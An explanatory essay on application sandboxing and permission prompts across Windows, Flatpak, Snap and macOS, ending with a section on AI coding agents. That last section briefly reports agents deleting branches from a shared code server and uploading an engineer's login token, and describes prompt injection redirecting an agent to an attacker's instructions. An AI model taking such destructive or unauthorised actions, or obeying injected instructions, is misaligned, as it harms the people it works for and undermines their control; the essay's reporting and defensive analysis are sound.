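In February 2026 Microsoft announced a different approach that doesn't depend on developers opting in. In *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent*, it promised that Windows would ask the user when a program tried to reach files, the camera or the microphone, or to install other software, "just like on your smartphone". The plan covers AI agents as well as ordinary programs. Windows has shown security prompts since Vista introduced User Account Control, but those were about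 administrator rights and left the user's own documents open to every program.

In *Windows desktop apps and privacy*, Microsoft has told users that the Windows privacy settings "don't control how desktop apps access personal data". For some kinds of data, the only sure protection it could offer was not to install the app.

A modest first part arrived on 21 August 2026, when Microsoft's *Windows 11 Insider Experimental Preview Build 26340.9233* (2026) gave testers separate camera, microphone and location settings for each desktop program. Before that, one switch had covered all desktop programs. A program that has never used the camera now has to ask the first time, but programs that already had access keep it. Huculak (2026) reported in *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade* that the settings had reached the more stable Beta version by 30 October.

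Files are not yet included, and they will be much harder to handle than microphone access, which few programs need and a video-calling program can request once. Almost every program opens files, often many at a time and without the user choosing each one, as Photos did when it listed 100,000 pictures. Microsoft has promised a gradual rollout in which "well-behaved" existing programs continue to work, but it has not publicly settled how Windows will distinguish a search tool from a program that is stealing documents when both read the whole disk.

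The other half of the February plan, Windows Baseline Security Mode, will by default allow only properly signed programs, services and drivers to run, though users and administrators can make exceptions. Programs will be able to check whether these protections are on and, according to WinFuture's *Baseline Protection* (2026), could then refuse to start on a PC with weak settings. Huculak (2026) reports in *Windows 11 will finally tell you which essential security protections your PC is missing* that Microsoft was also testing a Settings page that lists the protections a PC lacks.

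Some developers have their own reason to want Microsoft's plan. Electronic Arts' head of game security welcomed it because it would "raise the cost of cheating". A game company benefits when Windows keeps other people's software from tampering with its game, whereas a sandbox would mostly restrict the game itself. But a program that passes the signature check, like one notarized by Apple, still runs with the user's full authority.

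Windows is starting to show users which programs are sandboxed. Pureinfotech's *Builds 29576 and 28200.1873 for Windows 11 26H1* reported in April 2026 that Microsoft was adding an "Isolation" column to Task Manager to mark running programs that use AppContainer. Users have to right-click the column headings to turn it on, much as Mac users do in Activity Monitor.

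## Flatpak and Snap on Linux

Apple and Microsoft expected developers to sandbox their own programs. On Linux, Flatpak and Snap moved much of that work to packagers, who prepare programs for installation. Many packagers had no part in writing the programs they handle.

Linux users have traditionally installed programs from their distribution, a version of Linux such as Ubuntu, Fedora or Debian, and those programs run with all of the user's permissions. Flatpak and Snap are newer package formats that don't depend on the distribution's own libraries, so one package can run on many distributions. Both also sandbox the program. Most people get Flatpaks from a store called Flathub, though anyone can set up another. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, develops Snap and runs its only store. Someone who dislikes the sandboxed version of a program can often install the distribution's ordinary package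 instead.

Few Linux programs sandboxed themselves. Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, searched the source code of nearly every package in four free operating systems for direct use of the systems' sandboxing functions. They found it in 0.68% of packages on Debian, 0.62% on Fedora, 0.14% on FreeBSD and 1.48% on OpenBSD. The Debian figure overstates how many different programs used these functions, because 97 of the 406 sandboxed packages were versions of Firefox.

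Part of the reason for low adoption is the work involved. Linux's seccomp feature filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, so a developer has to know which calls the program needs. The developer of gmid, a small server program, wrote 549 lines of code for seccomp and only 96 for OpenBSD's simpler equivalent. But adoption is also very low on OpenBSD, so complexity can't be the whole explanation. *Playing in the Sandbox* describes a trial in which seven developers with seccomp experience tried to sandbox the same program and came up with different solutions.

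### How each sandbox works

Flatpak gives every program a private view of the file system. A small tool called bubblewrap builds this view using a kernel feature called namespaces. It starts with a nearly empty set of folders and adds the program's own files, a shared set of libraries and a private folder for data. The program can't open other files because they are missing from this view. If the program has permission to use the Pictures folder, bubblewrap adds that folder too.

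Bubblewrap also hides processes outside the sandbox, and a seccomp filter blocks some risky system calls, such as the one that lets a program inspect and control another. According to Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions*, a program with no extra permissions can't use the network, the user's files or any real device. It also can't open a window, so almost every Flatpak needs some permissions.

Snap relies mainly on AppArmor, a part of the Linux kernel that checks a program's actions against rules. Snap generates these rules from the program's permissions. AppArmor identifies files by their location and name, so a rule can allow access to a folder but exclude certain files inside it. When Flatpak gives a program access to a folder, it includes nearly everything inside. Snap also uses seccomp and a separate kernel feature that controls access to devices. But some distributions, including Fedora,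 don't use AppArmor, so most of Snap's protections don't work there.

In both systems, the packager lists an app's permissions in a manifest. Flatpak lets the packager name almost any folder, while Snap offers predefined permissions such as `camera` and `home`. Some of these stay off until the user enables them, unless the store has agreed to turn them on automatically.

A Snap can also use classic confinement, which despite its name means that the program runs without a sandbox. The Snap Store must approve this for each program. It lets developers publish code editors and similar tools in the store without claiming that they are sandboxed.

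### Packagers who cannot change the program

Dunlap, Enck and Reaves (2022) found in *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* that programs are commonly packaged by someone other than their developer, especially commercial ones such as Zoom and Slack. Blaede reports in *Flathub Safety*, however, that over half of the programs on Flathub now come from their developers or someone the developers have authorised. Outsiders, often volunteers, package the rest.

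An outside packager can edit a program's permissions but usually can't rewrite the program. If the program is written to find files by itself, the packager has to give it broad access or leave some features broken.

Developers don't always know what their programs need. Matt (2023), a developer, wrote to a security mailing list that his software could run with different libraries and plug-ins, so he didn't know all the system calls it might make. The packager for a particular distribution knew which parts were present. He said developers like him would gladly use a sandbox that packagers provided, but he thought it was somewhat unreasonable to expect packagers to work out exactly what his software needed.

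Portals are meant to make broad file permissions unnecessary. A portal is a system service that performs a task for a sandboxed program, usually after the user has agreed. The file portal is a powerbox, and others handle printing, screenshots and the camera. Apple's powerbox gives access to a file at its original location, but Flatpak's makes the file available at a private location inside the sandbox. *overview of flatpaks permission models* (TheEvilSkeleton, 2023) shows this with Upscaler, a program that enlarges images.

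The program has to ask the portal for the file, so its code has to support portals. Many programs get this support from their toolkit, the library that draws their windows and dialogs. GTK 3 and Qt 5, two common Linux toolkits, use portals automatically. Flathub's main administrator, ramcq (2018), wrote in *Flatpaks, sandboxes and security*, a reply to critics, that many programs with access to the whole home folder used the older GTK 2 or Electron, neither of which supported portals yet. Packagers could do little except wait, and Dunlap and colleagues noted that Electron's developers and users spent five years discussing a better file dialog for Linux.

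A new file dialog isn't enough for some programs because, as on the Mac, they also use related files that the user didn't pick. A post on Flathub's forum, *How much filesystem permissions are too much?*, gives the example of a web page whose formatting is in a separate file.

### Inkscape as a Flatpak and as a Snap

Dunlap and colleagues printed simplified manifests for Inkscape, a drawing program, from both stores in 2020. The Flatpak had the `host` permission, which covers nearly all the user's files and most folders elsewhere on the computer. The Snap had `home` and `removable-media`. Both versions could therefore open drawings almost anywhere a typical user would keep them, but their access to other files differed.

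| What the program might try to reach | Flatpak with `host` | Snap with `home` and `removable-media` |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary documents and pictures in the home folder | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden files in the home folder, such as SSH keys | Yes, with a few exceptions | Only Inkscape's own settings |
| Memory sticks and external disks | Yes | Yes, when the permission is on |
| Folders elsewhere on the disk | Many of them, if the user's account can open them | No general access |

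If a user opened a malicious drawing that exploited a bug in Inkscape, the attacker could read or delete the user's letters and photographs in either version, because Inkscape can access them even if the user has not opened them. Neither manifest lists direct network access, so sending the files to someone else would be harder.

Inkscape's Flatpak lets the attacker get around this limit in the same way that BBEdit's access to the whole disk does on the Mac. The `host` permission lets Inkscape add commands to the terminal's hidden start-up file, and those commands later run outside the sandbox with network access. Snap's `home` permission blocks this route because it excludes hidden files.

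The Flatpak manifest also includes a permission to contact a service called `org.gtk.vfs`. According to Flatpak's documentation, no program should request this permission because no such service exists. The permission did no harm, but its inclusion suggests that packagers sometimes add permissions without knowing what those permissions do.

### The 283 programs in both stores

In September 2020, Dunlap and colleagues collected all 919 programs on Flathub and all 2,264 in the Snap Store. They compared only the 283 programs they found in both, because many Snaps are server software or command-line tools and a direct comparison of the stores would have been misleading.

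Of the Flatpaks, 27.6% had access to `host` and another 14.1% had access to `home`, which includes hidden files. These 41.7% could act outside the sandbox by changing another program's start-up files. The true share may be slightly lower because four programs requested read-only access, which would not allow this. Among the Snaps, 9.9% used classic confinement, which provides no sandbox.

The other 90.1% of Snaps did not necessarily keep the user's documents private. In the study's chart of common permissions, 78% of the sandboxed Snaps had `home` and 80% had network access, so at least 58% had both. Those Snaps could read the user's ordinary documents and send them elsewhere without escaping the sandbox. Snap was better at stopping a program from gaining new powers than at limiting its access to files. The study did not count a less common escape route, in which a Snap with `home` replaces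 a program that the user keeps in a visible folder.

Packagers were more careful with access other than to files. Linux programs send messages to each other through a system called D-Bus, and a packager can allow contact with particular services or with all of them. In the user's session, 42% of the Flatpaks could contact only particular services, and 2% could contact all of them. Packagers restricted device access less, with 36% of the Flatpaks using narrow permissions and 25% broad ones. In both systems, packagers could only turn network access on or off.

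These results suggest that packagers usually choose a narrow permission when one is enough. File access was the exception, probably because a narrower permission would often have stopped people from opening their files.

The researchers rechecked the same programs ten months later. About 30% had changed their permissions, and about 90% of the permission types that packagers had added were fine-grained. Signal, a messaging program, replaced access to the whole home folder with access to particular folders. The Snap version of Skype moved from classic confinement into the sandbox. But a new permission gives a program more access unless it replaces a broader one, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show that the sandboxes became tighter.

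### Testing whether the permissions were right

When two packages of the same program have different permissions, at least one packager may have made a mistake. An experienced tester tried the programs whose two packages differed in whether they had file or network access. The tester looked for features that needed the permission and, if they found none, removed it to see whether anything broke.

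| Access tested | Flatpaks with too little | Snaps with too little | Flatpaks with too much | Snaps with too much |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Files | 10 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| Network | 9 | 0 | 5 | 37 |

The Flatpak version of NordPass, a password manager, had too little access to import passwords easily. The dialog for choosing a password file showed only files inside the sandbox, so the user first had to move the file there by hand. The Snap version of Mr. Rescue, a firefighting game, had permission to use the home folder but didn't need it. When the tester removed that permission, the game still worked perfectly, including its record of past scores.

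Packagers gave programs too little file access about as often as too much (17 cases against 15), but they gave too much network access far more often than too little (42 against 9). The study describes the two errors as almost equally common overall, but its counts support this only for files. Fifteen of the 37 Snaps with unnecessary network access were KDE programs with identical permissions, so somebody had probably used one list for all of them.

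The test could not detect errors that both packagers made, so the real number is probably higher. As on the Mac, users are likely to notice only the missing permissions. Frustrated NordPass users may switch to an unsandboxed version.

### What the critics measured

In October 2018 a website called flatkill disputed Flatpak's reputation for security. OMG! Ubuntu's *new website claims flatpak is a security nightmare* (2018) lists its main complaints: many Flatpaks could write to the user's files, most did not really run in a sandbox, and security updates were slow or missing. Two years later, *Flatpak - a security nightmare*, by the same author, reported that almost all popular programs on Flathub, including Inkscape, the image editor GIMP and the media player VLC, still had access to `host` or `home`, while users still saw a reassuring "sandboxed" icon.

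Ramcq had answered the first criticism by arguing that a sandbox with gaps still blocks some attacks. He said Flathub planned to tighten its requirements as more toolkits supported portals. He also pointed out that Flatpak had other purposes, such as getting new programs to people whose distributions update slowly. Those benefits attract packagers who may not care about sandboxing, but they also give Flathub a reason to accept programs that need broad permissions.

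Dunlap and colleagues replied more bluntly that their data "debunks speculation" that most programs could access all the host's files. They were right about their sample, which gave a little-known game the same weight as VLC, but flatkill's author had been writing about popular programs. Popular programs that edit or play the user's files are especially likely to need broad access, so flatkill's claim could be roughly right even though only 41.7% of the Flatpaks in the study could escape the sandbox.

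The study also attributed the weaknesses to packagers, not to the design of Flatpak or Snap, but this is hard to reconcile with its own results. Snap's `home` permission excluded the hidden start-up files and Flatpak's didn't, which is a difference in design. The study later listed older programs, toolkits and parts of Linux among the causes of weak permissions.

In *response to flatkill org* (2021), TheEvilSkeleton, a Flathub contributor, partly agreed with the critics. By then, Flatpak had stopped programs with home access from changing the folder that holds users' own permission settings. TheEvilSkeleton suggested protecting the terminal's start-up files in the same way. Flatpak's current documentation still doesn't list those files among the exceptions to the `home` permission.

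In *Flatpak is not a sandbox*, hanako (2022) tested ten popular programs, including web browsers, document viewers and messaging apps. Hanako opened a command line inside each sandbox to imitate an attacker who had already taken over the program, then escaped from all ten. Five could write to the user's home folder. The other five protected the home folder but had access to X11, an older Linux display system that lets one program send keystrokes to another's window.

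Dunlap and colleagues had left X11 out of their count because they reasoned that a program with the X11 permission could run safely on the many Linux computers that now use Wayland, a newer display system that keeps programs' windows apart. Hanako's test computer used Wayland too, but it could still run older X11 programs, and the attack worked through those. The danger therefore depends partly on which other programs the user has open. If the researchers had counted X11 as an escape route, far fewer than 58.3% of the Flatpaks would have passed.

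Hanako used a strict definition of a sandbox, taken from browsers and phones, where any escape is a flaw that developers have to fix. Flatpak fails that standard because many escapes use permissions that a packager granted on purpose. Hanako compared the remaining protection to moving a server to an unusual address, which stops only careless attackers.

This criticism is too harsh when a user distrusts a program for other reasons. A commercial chat program might collect more information than its users expect, but its maker is unlikely to tamper with users' start-up files or type into their other windows. Running the program as a Flatpak without access to the home folder prevents it from simply looking through their documents. Hanako's test simulated a determined attacker, so it could not measure this benefit. The critics are mostly right about programs like VLC, which Hanako found could write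 to the home folder.

The complaint about updates is better supported for Snap. Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025), in *Snaps*, downloaded 6,797 of the 6,908 Snaps listed in June 2025 and found that the average one had gone between two and four years without an update. Firefox and Chromium were exceptions. An old program may contain bugs that attackers already know about, and its permissions have not been updated either.

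### Warnings and user controls

Flathub now shows safety labels based on a program's permissions, such as "Probably safe" and "Potentially unsafe". Blochberger and colleagues suggested that Apple show similar warnings for unsandboxed Mac programs. Some stores also tell users when an update will increase a program's static permissions, which its packager sets in advance.

Developers have complained that the labels can be misleading. In *Why did adding notification support in my app label it potentially unsafe?*, the developer of a weather program describes how adding storm alerts moved it from "Probably safe" to "Potentially unsafe". The program had contacted the notification service directly, so its developer could fix the problem by switching to the portal. A participant in *Some feedback about the safety rating* pointed out that several other permissions have no portal to replace them,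 and expected people to start ignoring the ratings.

Another developer, in *App has "Unsafe" rating on Flathub*, objected to a red warning on a program that needed access to the home folder. GNOME Software, an app for browsing and installing programs, showed no such warning for GNOME's own file manager because the distribution had approved it. People may have good reasons to trust their distribution, but its ordinary packages run with all of the user's permissions. A packager who added a weak sandbox could therefore get a more alarming label than one who added none.

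*"Potentially unsafe" label should be reserved for actual unsafe things* claimed that Flathub gave the warning to 99% of its programs. That figure is probably exaggerated, but a warning that covers both a missing notification portal and access to every document has the same weakness as Microsoft's label for full-trust programs.

Users can also change a Flatpak's permissions, most easily with a program called Flatseal. They can block its access to the home folder or the network, for example, or give it more access. Linux Magazine's *Breaking the Mold* describes people whose code editor can't see their project folders or whose video editor can't find a second disk. Flatseal lets them grant the missing access, but doing so weakens the sandbox. Snap users can change a package's permissions only if the packager has listed them.

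Hanako thought recommending Flatseal as a security tool was dangerous, since most people would overlook some way for an app to escape the sandbox. The warning is fair for anyone hoping to contain malware, but a user who only wants to keep a game away from their documents needs less expertise.

### Tighter rules and missing portals in 2025 and 2026

Flathub's reviewers now require packagers to justify broad permissions, and they check permission changes before releasing an update. Flathub's *Requirements* describe large development tools as generally unsuitable for the sandbox, so Flathub accepts them only if the developer submits the program or has promised to support the Flatpak version. Coda and SourceTree had similar problems on the Mac, but Flathub lets the developer decide whether to support a sandboxed version.

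By March 2026 Flathub had made portals mandatory when a suitable one exists, with exceptions decided case by case, according to a rule quoted in the forum post *Flatpak request for Zordeer* (2026). Zordeer runs Windows programs on Linux, and its packager argued in the post that the file portal could not properly handle the folders such programs need. Flathub's reviewers decide what counts as "suitable", which gives them some of the power that Mac developers complained about, though a rejected packager can publish the Flatpak elsewhere.

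Portals were also improving slowly. In the status report *Flatpak and Portals*, Wick (2026), a Flatpak maintainer, recalled that the project was stagnant in 2025. Maintainers had left, and proposed features waited months or years for review. By May 2026 Wick had taken over releases and others were helping with reviews, but big changes were still impractical because so much software depended on the old design.

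Since Flatpak 1.17, packagers can limit a broad permission to systems that lack the portal meant to replace it. Before that, a program that could use the new USB portal still needed permission for every device, because older systems didn't have the portal. The developers also fixed a bug that made the file portal lose track of a user's files after a restart, the same problem that had made a sandboxed SourceTree seem useless in 2012.

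Portals for passkeys, VPNs, serial devices and audio were still only planned. Flatpak's existing sound permission lets an app both play sound and record from the microphone. Snap already had a separate permission for playback. Within ten months, 40 of the Snaps in the 2022 study had switched to it, so packagers evidently adopt narrower permissions when they are available.

The sandbox can fail even when the permissions are right. Linux Journal's *When Flatpak's Sandbox Cracks* describes a 2024 flaw that let a malicious program misuse a portal to run commands outside the sandbox. A later security audit found another escape that Wick called really hard to fix. The fix broke Steam and every Chromium-based program, and the developers spent a week resolving the problems it caused. Flatpak's developers could correct both flaws for everyone, unlike an escape through a permission for the home folder.

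In May 2026, *Flatpak Next* (Vovk and Wick, 2026) proposed a replacement that would separate how people get programs from whether those programs are sandboxed. Programs from sources the user trusts could run with no sandbox, and everything else would always be fully sandboxed. This would end the confusing cases in which Flatpak calls a program sandboxed but lets it change almost all the user's files. It would also force more packagers to choose between waiting for portal support and giving up the sandbox. The developers expected users not to notice the change, but gave no date for it.

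## Permission prompts on Windows Vista and macOS

A permission list covers only what a developer or packager could foresee, and a powerbox covers only the files a user picks by hand. For anything else, the system has to allow the action, refuse it, or prompt the user, as some AI agents now do before running a command. The system cannot determine on its own whether a program should be recording the screen, for example, because that depends on what the user wants from the program. But every prompt takes some of the user's attention, even when the program is harmless. Linux users who change permissions in Flatseal can at least choose when to consider them.

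### How Windows Vista asked

Before Vista, most people used Windows with administrator rights, so they and every program they started could change almost anything on the machine. Developers came to depend on this access. On Windows XP, even looking at the time zone in the control panel required administrator rights.

User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Vista in 2006, held those rights back until the user agreed to hand them over:

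1. When an administrator logs in, Windows creates two access tokens, one with ordinary rights and one with administrator rights. Programs start with the ordinary one.
2. A program asks for administrator rights, for example to install software.
3. Windows dims the screen and shows a prompt on a separate "secure desktop", where other programs can't draw a false publisher's name over the real one.
4. If the user agrees, the program runs with the administrator token. A user with a standard account has to enter an administrator's password instead.

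UAC is a consent system, not a sandbox. A program that never triggers a prompt still has all of the user's ordinary rights, and one that the user approves gets administrator rights as well. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft pointed out in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009) that malware without administrator rights can still steal or delete all the user's data and start itself at every login.

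### Why the prompts became rarer

Ben Fathi published Microsoft's figures in *User Account Control* (2008). They came largely from people who had agreed to send the company usage data. In Vista's first months, at least one prompt appeared in 50% of sessions (a session runs from logging on to logging off, up to 24 hours). With Vista's first service pack, this fell to 33%. The number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell 78%, from 775,312 to 168,149, by August 2008.

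Developers probably weren't responsible for the whole decline in prompts. As Fathi acknowledged, people install most of their software when a PC is new, so prompts would have become rarer anyway as the first Vista machines aged. But many developers did change their programs, at first faster than Microsoft did. Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Its components accounted for 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts in the original Vista and 29 of the 50 after the service pack.

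According to Russinovich, the prompt was mainly meant for convenience, not security. If people had had to switch to an administrator account whenever they needed one, most would have switched once and stayed there, and developers would have kept assuming administrator rights. The prompt let people work with ordinary rights most of the time, which gave developers a reason to write programs that could run that way.

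UAC was better than Apple's sandbox rule at getting developers to comply because it applied to every Windows program, wherever people got it, and complying removed a dialog instead of adding one.

The improvement came with drawbacks for users, though. One user told Microsoft that it was annoying to have to confirm "what I just told the computer to do". Home administrators approved 89% of prompts in Vista and 91% after the service pack, and Fathi worried that they were clicking out of habit. In one of Microsoft's lab studies, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

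### What Windows 7 relaxed

By default, Windows 7 prompted only when a program that wasn't part of Windows asked for administrator rights. Most Windows components that needed those rights now got them automatically if they had the Windows signature and were in a protected folder. Windows 7 also offered four prompt settings instead of Vista's on and off. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* also lists prompts that the company merged and tasks that no longer caused one, such as pairing a Bluetooth device. Microsoft expected 29% fewer prompts overall, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

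Users had asked since the Vista beta for a way to exempt trusted programs from the prompts. Microsoft refused because developers might then have stopped changing their programs to run without administrator rights, or had their installers add the programs to the exemption list. Users therefore had to approve a prompt each time they opened a program that required those rights, partly to keep pressure on its developer to fix it.

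Microsoft originally hoped to make UAC a security boundary, a barrier that a program with ordinary rights could not cross. Russinovich wrote that the company gave up this goal for the sake of usability and compatibility with existing software. For an installer without a digital signature, for example, the prompt showed little more than a file name. Malware already on the PC could wait for the user to run `Setup.exe`, then swap in its own file with the same name. Even a user who read the prompt carefully could approve the malware, because the name matched the installer they had just downloaded. Some people also noticed that an ordinary program could exploit the new automatic approvals to get administrator rights with no prompt.

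### The Mac's own prompts

Apple made fun of Vista's prompts in a television advertisement, according to heise online's *macOS 15*, but later added many of its own. Starting with macOS Mojave in 2018, a program needed the user's consent to use the camera or microphone, or to control another program with Apple events. Catalina extended this requirement in 2019 to screen recording and to the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

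These controls, which Apple calls Transparency, Consent and Control, are separate from the App Sandbox and also apply to programs that don't use it. Developers who had left the store to avoid the sandbox still faced the prompts. The controls cover far less than a sandbox does, because an unsandboxed program can still read whatever Apple hasn't put on the protected list. For programs that need access to nearly everything, such as backup tools, the user can turn on Full Disk Access, a very coarse permission, in the system settings.

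Complaints about macOS permission prompts had begun by 2019. Michael Tsai's index, *Posts Tagged “Transparency Consent and Control (TCC)”*, includes two posts from that year, "Annoying Catalina Security Features" and "Catalina Vista". The loudest complaints came in 2024, over screen recording.

### Screen recording in macOS Sequoia

In summer 2024, Apple tested a version of macOS Sequoia that made users confirm every week, and after every restart, that a program they had already approved could keep recording the screen. Engadget's *macOS Sequoia may require weekly permissions for screen recording apps* reported that this was intentional.

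Many programs that need macOS's screen recording permission don't record anything in the usual sense. *Sequoia Screen Recording Prompts and the Persistent Content Capture Entitlement* (2024), Tsai's collection of reactions, includes several examples. The image editor Acorn reads the screen so that users can pick a colour from another program's window. Default Folder X, which adds features to file dialogs, briefly covers the dialog with a picture of itself while it makes adjustments, then throws the picture away. To spare users a "scary" weekly warning, its developer considered using a blank window instead, though he called that ugly.

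Apple's change responded to a real problem. John C. Welch, one of the people Tsai quotes, pointed out that a program with permanent permission could take screenshots and upload them without most users ever knowing. A trustworthy program can also change owners. Nick Heer mentioned that Bartender, a menu bar utility, had recently done so, but he noted that Apple's prompt didn't show who the developer was or whether the developer had changed. The prompt therefore gave users no information about the danger that best justified it.

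Apple had a better mechanism for some programs, the system window picker, which works like a powerbox for the screen by letting the user choose a window to share. This suits a video call but not a colour picker that has to work anywhere on the screen. The developer Daniel Jalkut said the prompts appeared even with Apple's newest programming interfaces. Users read in the prompt that the program was "requesting to bypass the system private window picker". Adam Engst, who has written about Macs for decades, admitted he didn't know what an earlier version of this phrase meant.

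Apple backed down in stages. In August, MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024) reported that the weekly prompt had become monthly, and Apple also dropped the prompt after each restart. The monthly version shipped in September. MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024) reported that version 15.1, due in late October, would show fewer prompts for programs that people used regularly, but users still could not turn them off permanently.

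Employers could turn off the screenshot reminders on Macs they managed. Other people stopped them by editing the file where macOS kept the approval dates. A small program called Amnesia did this, and another published method was to give Terminal Full Disk Access and edit the file from there. Anyone who left that access on stopped the reminders but let the commands they ran in Terminal reach nearly all their protected files.

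OSnews' *macOS Sequoia will nag you every week* called the comparison with Vista unfair because Vista's many prompts came from the large amount of existing Windows software. The difference is real, but I don't think it helps Apple's case, because a Vista developer could usually remove a prompt by fixing the program.

 Many of the Mac developers whose programs triggered Sequoia's prompts had nothing to fix.

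### Whether people could answer the questions

Users approved 89% of Vista's prompts. Most prompts came from harmless programs, so someone who read every word would also have approved most of them, and the high rate doesn't show that people were careless. The approval rate for harmful programs would be more useful, but Microsoft's figures don't include it.

Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010), in *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, studied and interviewed 45 Windows users. All 45 used an administrator account, 91% were unaware of the benefits of an account with fewer rights, and 69% did not use UAC correctly. Using an administrator account is weak evidence of carelessness, since Windows made the first account an administrator account by default. The 91% figure suggests that most people didn't know they had a choice to make.

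*Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011) tested whether people could set up a sandbox themselves. The 39 participants were mainly computing students and members of Linux and security groups. Each used three Linux tools, in random order, to confine the Opera web browser and a Tetris game modified to behave like malware.

SELinux required users to type commands and edit rules by hand. AppArmor, which Snap also relies on, monitored the program as it ran, then prompted the user to allow or deny each action. The third tool, FBAC-LSM, had the user specify the kind of program, such as "Game" or "Web Browser", and derived most of the rules from that. The researchers had built FBAC-LSM themselves but didn't tell the participants.

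| Tool | Opera confined | Confined and still running | Share of those tested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SELinux | 7 of 31 | 3 | 10% |
| AppArmor | 25 of 38 | 14 | 37% |
| FBAC-LSM | 35 of 39 | 34 | 87% |

The SELinux row leaves out seven people whose virtual machines froze at startup, apparently because of rules they had written.

The game is the better test of prompts because many of its requests were harmful. With AppArmor, 74% of participants let the game read the file that holds the system's scrambled passwords, and 58% let it into Firefox's folder, which can contain saved passwords. Schreuders and colleagues describe these as shares of the people whose AppArmor rules were in force, but the percentages fit all 38 people tested, not the 27 with working rules. If the other 11 counted as allowing everything, most of the 27 (17 people, or 63%) still let the game read the password file.

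Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. Carelessness seems an unlikely explanation, because the people who missed the suspicious requests included security professionals and system administrators, and the same participants did much better with FBAC-LSM. Among people who had confined the game with both tools, it could reach an average of 14.5 sensitive resources under AppArmor and 6.0 under FBAC-LSM. They spent about 40 minutes on FBAC-LSM and 29 on AppArmor, yet rated FBAC-LSM the most efficient of the three tools, which shows that they were willing to spend the time when they understood the questions.

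The researchers had warned participants that the game might be malicious, so the results also don't fit the idea that people ignore prompts because nearly all of them are harmless. Participants may have cared less because nothing of their own was at risk, but the most likely explanation is that most of them couldn't tell a dangerous file name from an ordinary one. Microsoft found something similar when it tested new designs for the UAC prompt. Only 13% of participants could explain why they were seeing Vista's prompt, compared with 83% for the new designs.

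### When reading a prompt is worth it

Suppose a user will see 1,000 prompts, one of them harmful, and reading each takes five seconds. Reading them all takes about 83 minutes. If reading always catches the harmful prompt and clicking without reading never does, then reading is worthwhile whenever the harm would be worse than losing 83 minutes, which is about $42 for someone who values their time at $30 an hour. Cleaning up after malware can easily cost more, so this user should read the prompts.

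Whether reading the prompts is worth the user's time depends on how rare harmful prompts are and how hard they are to recognise. The table shows how many hours a user would have to lose to a missed harm before reading the prompts saved time overall.

| Chance that a reader recognises the harmful prompt | One prompt in 1,000 is harmful | One in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1.4 hours | 139 hours |
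| 50% | 2.8 hours | 278 hours |
| 10% | 14 hours | 1,389 hours |

Ignoring prompts is therefore reasonable in some of these cases and a mistake in others. Nobody can say which case most users are in without knowing how many real prompts are harmful. Ignoring prompts is more reasonable than it looks, both because recognition rates in the studies were low and because refusing a prompt prevents only some of the damage. Malware that fails to get administrator rights in Vista can still delete the user's photographs, so the calculation should count only the additional damage that those rights would allow. However, some of the harm may fall on other people, such as an employer whose network the malware reaches, and a user thinking only of their own time would leave that out.

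Reading time is also a small part of what people complain about. The blogger Matt Birchler counted 16 screen-recording prompts a month on his Mac. At five seconds each, he would spend 16 minutes a year reading them. But the prompts also interrupted his work. Craig Hockenberry, who develops the design tool xScope, described dealing with one prompt for so long that he forgot which bug he had been about to fix. If each interruption takes a minute, 1,000 prompts take nearly 17 hours. Apple and Microsoft should consider this lost time when deciding whether to show a prompt, but it shouldn't affect whether users read one, because they have already been interrupted by the time it appears.

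### Asking less in macOS 27

Apple has begun to replace some permission prompts with automatic denials. From macOS 15 on, users saw a prompt when a program tried to open files in another developer's container. macOS 27, released in September 2026, denies access without a prompt, and users who want to allow it have to do so in the privacy settings. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* warns developers that the denial can look like a missing file. In *Accessing preferences in another app's sandbox*, a developer testing the beta describes an installer that could no longer change a screen saver's settings and did not trigger a prompt.

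Apple also extended this protection to the data of some unsandboxed programs. One user quoted in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* found that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's folder but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. A reader complained that people are supposed to be able to edit some of Firefox's files by hand, and wanted a way to opt out. Refusing access by default spares users from answering prompts, but Apple then has to guess correctly which access all of them would want to refuse.

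For employer-managed Macs, Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates* describes a single prompt that covers all the permissions a program needs, with "Allow" as the default button. The employer makes most of the decision, and the employee only confirms it. Apple says the existing prompts can lead to incorrect choices, and mentions "prompt fatigue" when describing the same change for websites.

Other Mac users still get separate prompts. In November 2026 The Eclectic Light Company complained that setting up a new program was too often "a series of skirmishes with privacy settings". That month Apple was also testing a new approach to Full Disk Access, after announcing changes to the setting in response to the risks of AI agents (MacRumors, *macOS Golden Gate Release Candidate Now Available*, 2026).

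## Coding agents and their sandboxes

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read a programming project, edit its files and run commands until it has finished a task. The model chooses the commands as it works, so nobody can list in advance everything the agent will need. Without a sandbox, each command runs with all the permissions of the person who started the agent.

An agent can misuse this authority even when its software has no bug. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code server, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. A trustworthy agent can therefore start following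 an attacker's instructions partway through a task, which blurs the old distinction between trustworthy and hostile programs.

### What four sandboxes allow by default

Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI all run on the programmer's own computer. All four have a sandbox, but only Codex and Cursor turn it on by default. The table draws on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

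| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode | No |
| Mac | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt or a container |
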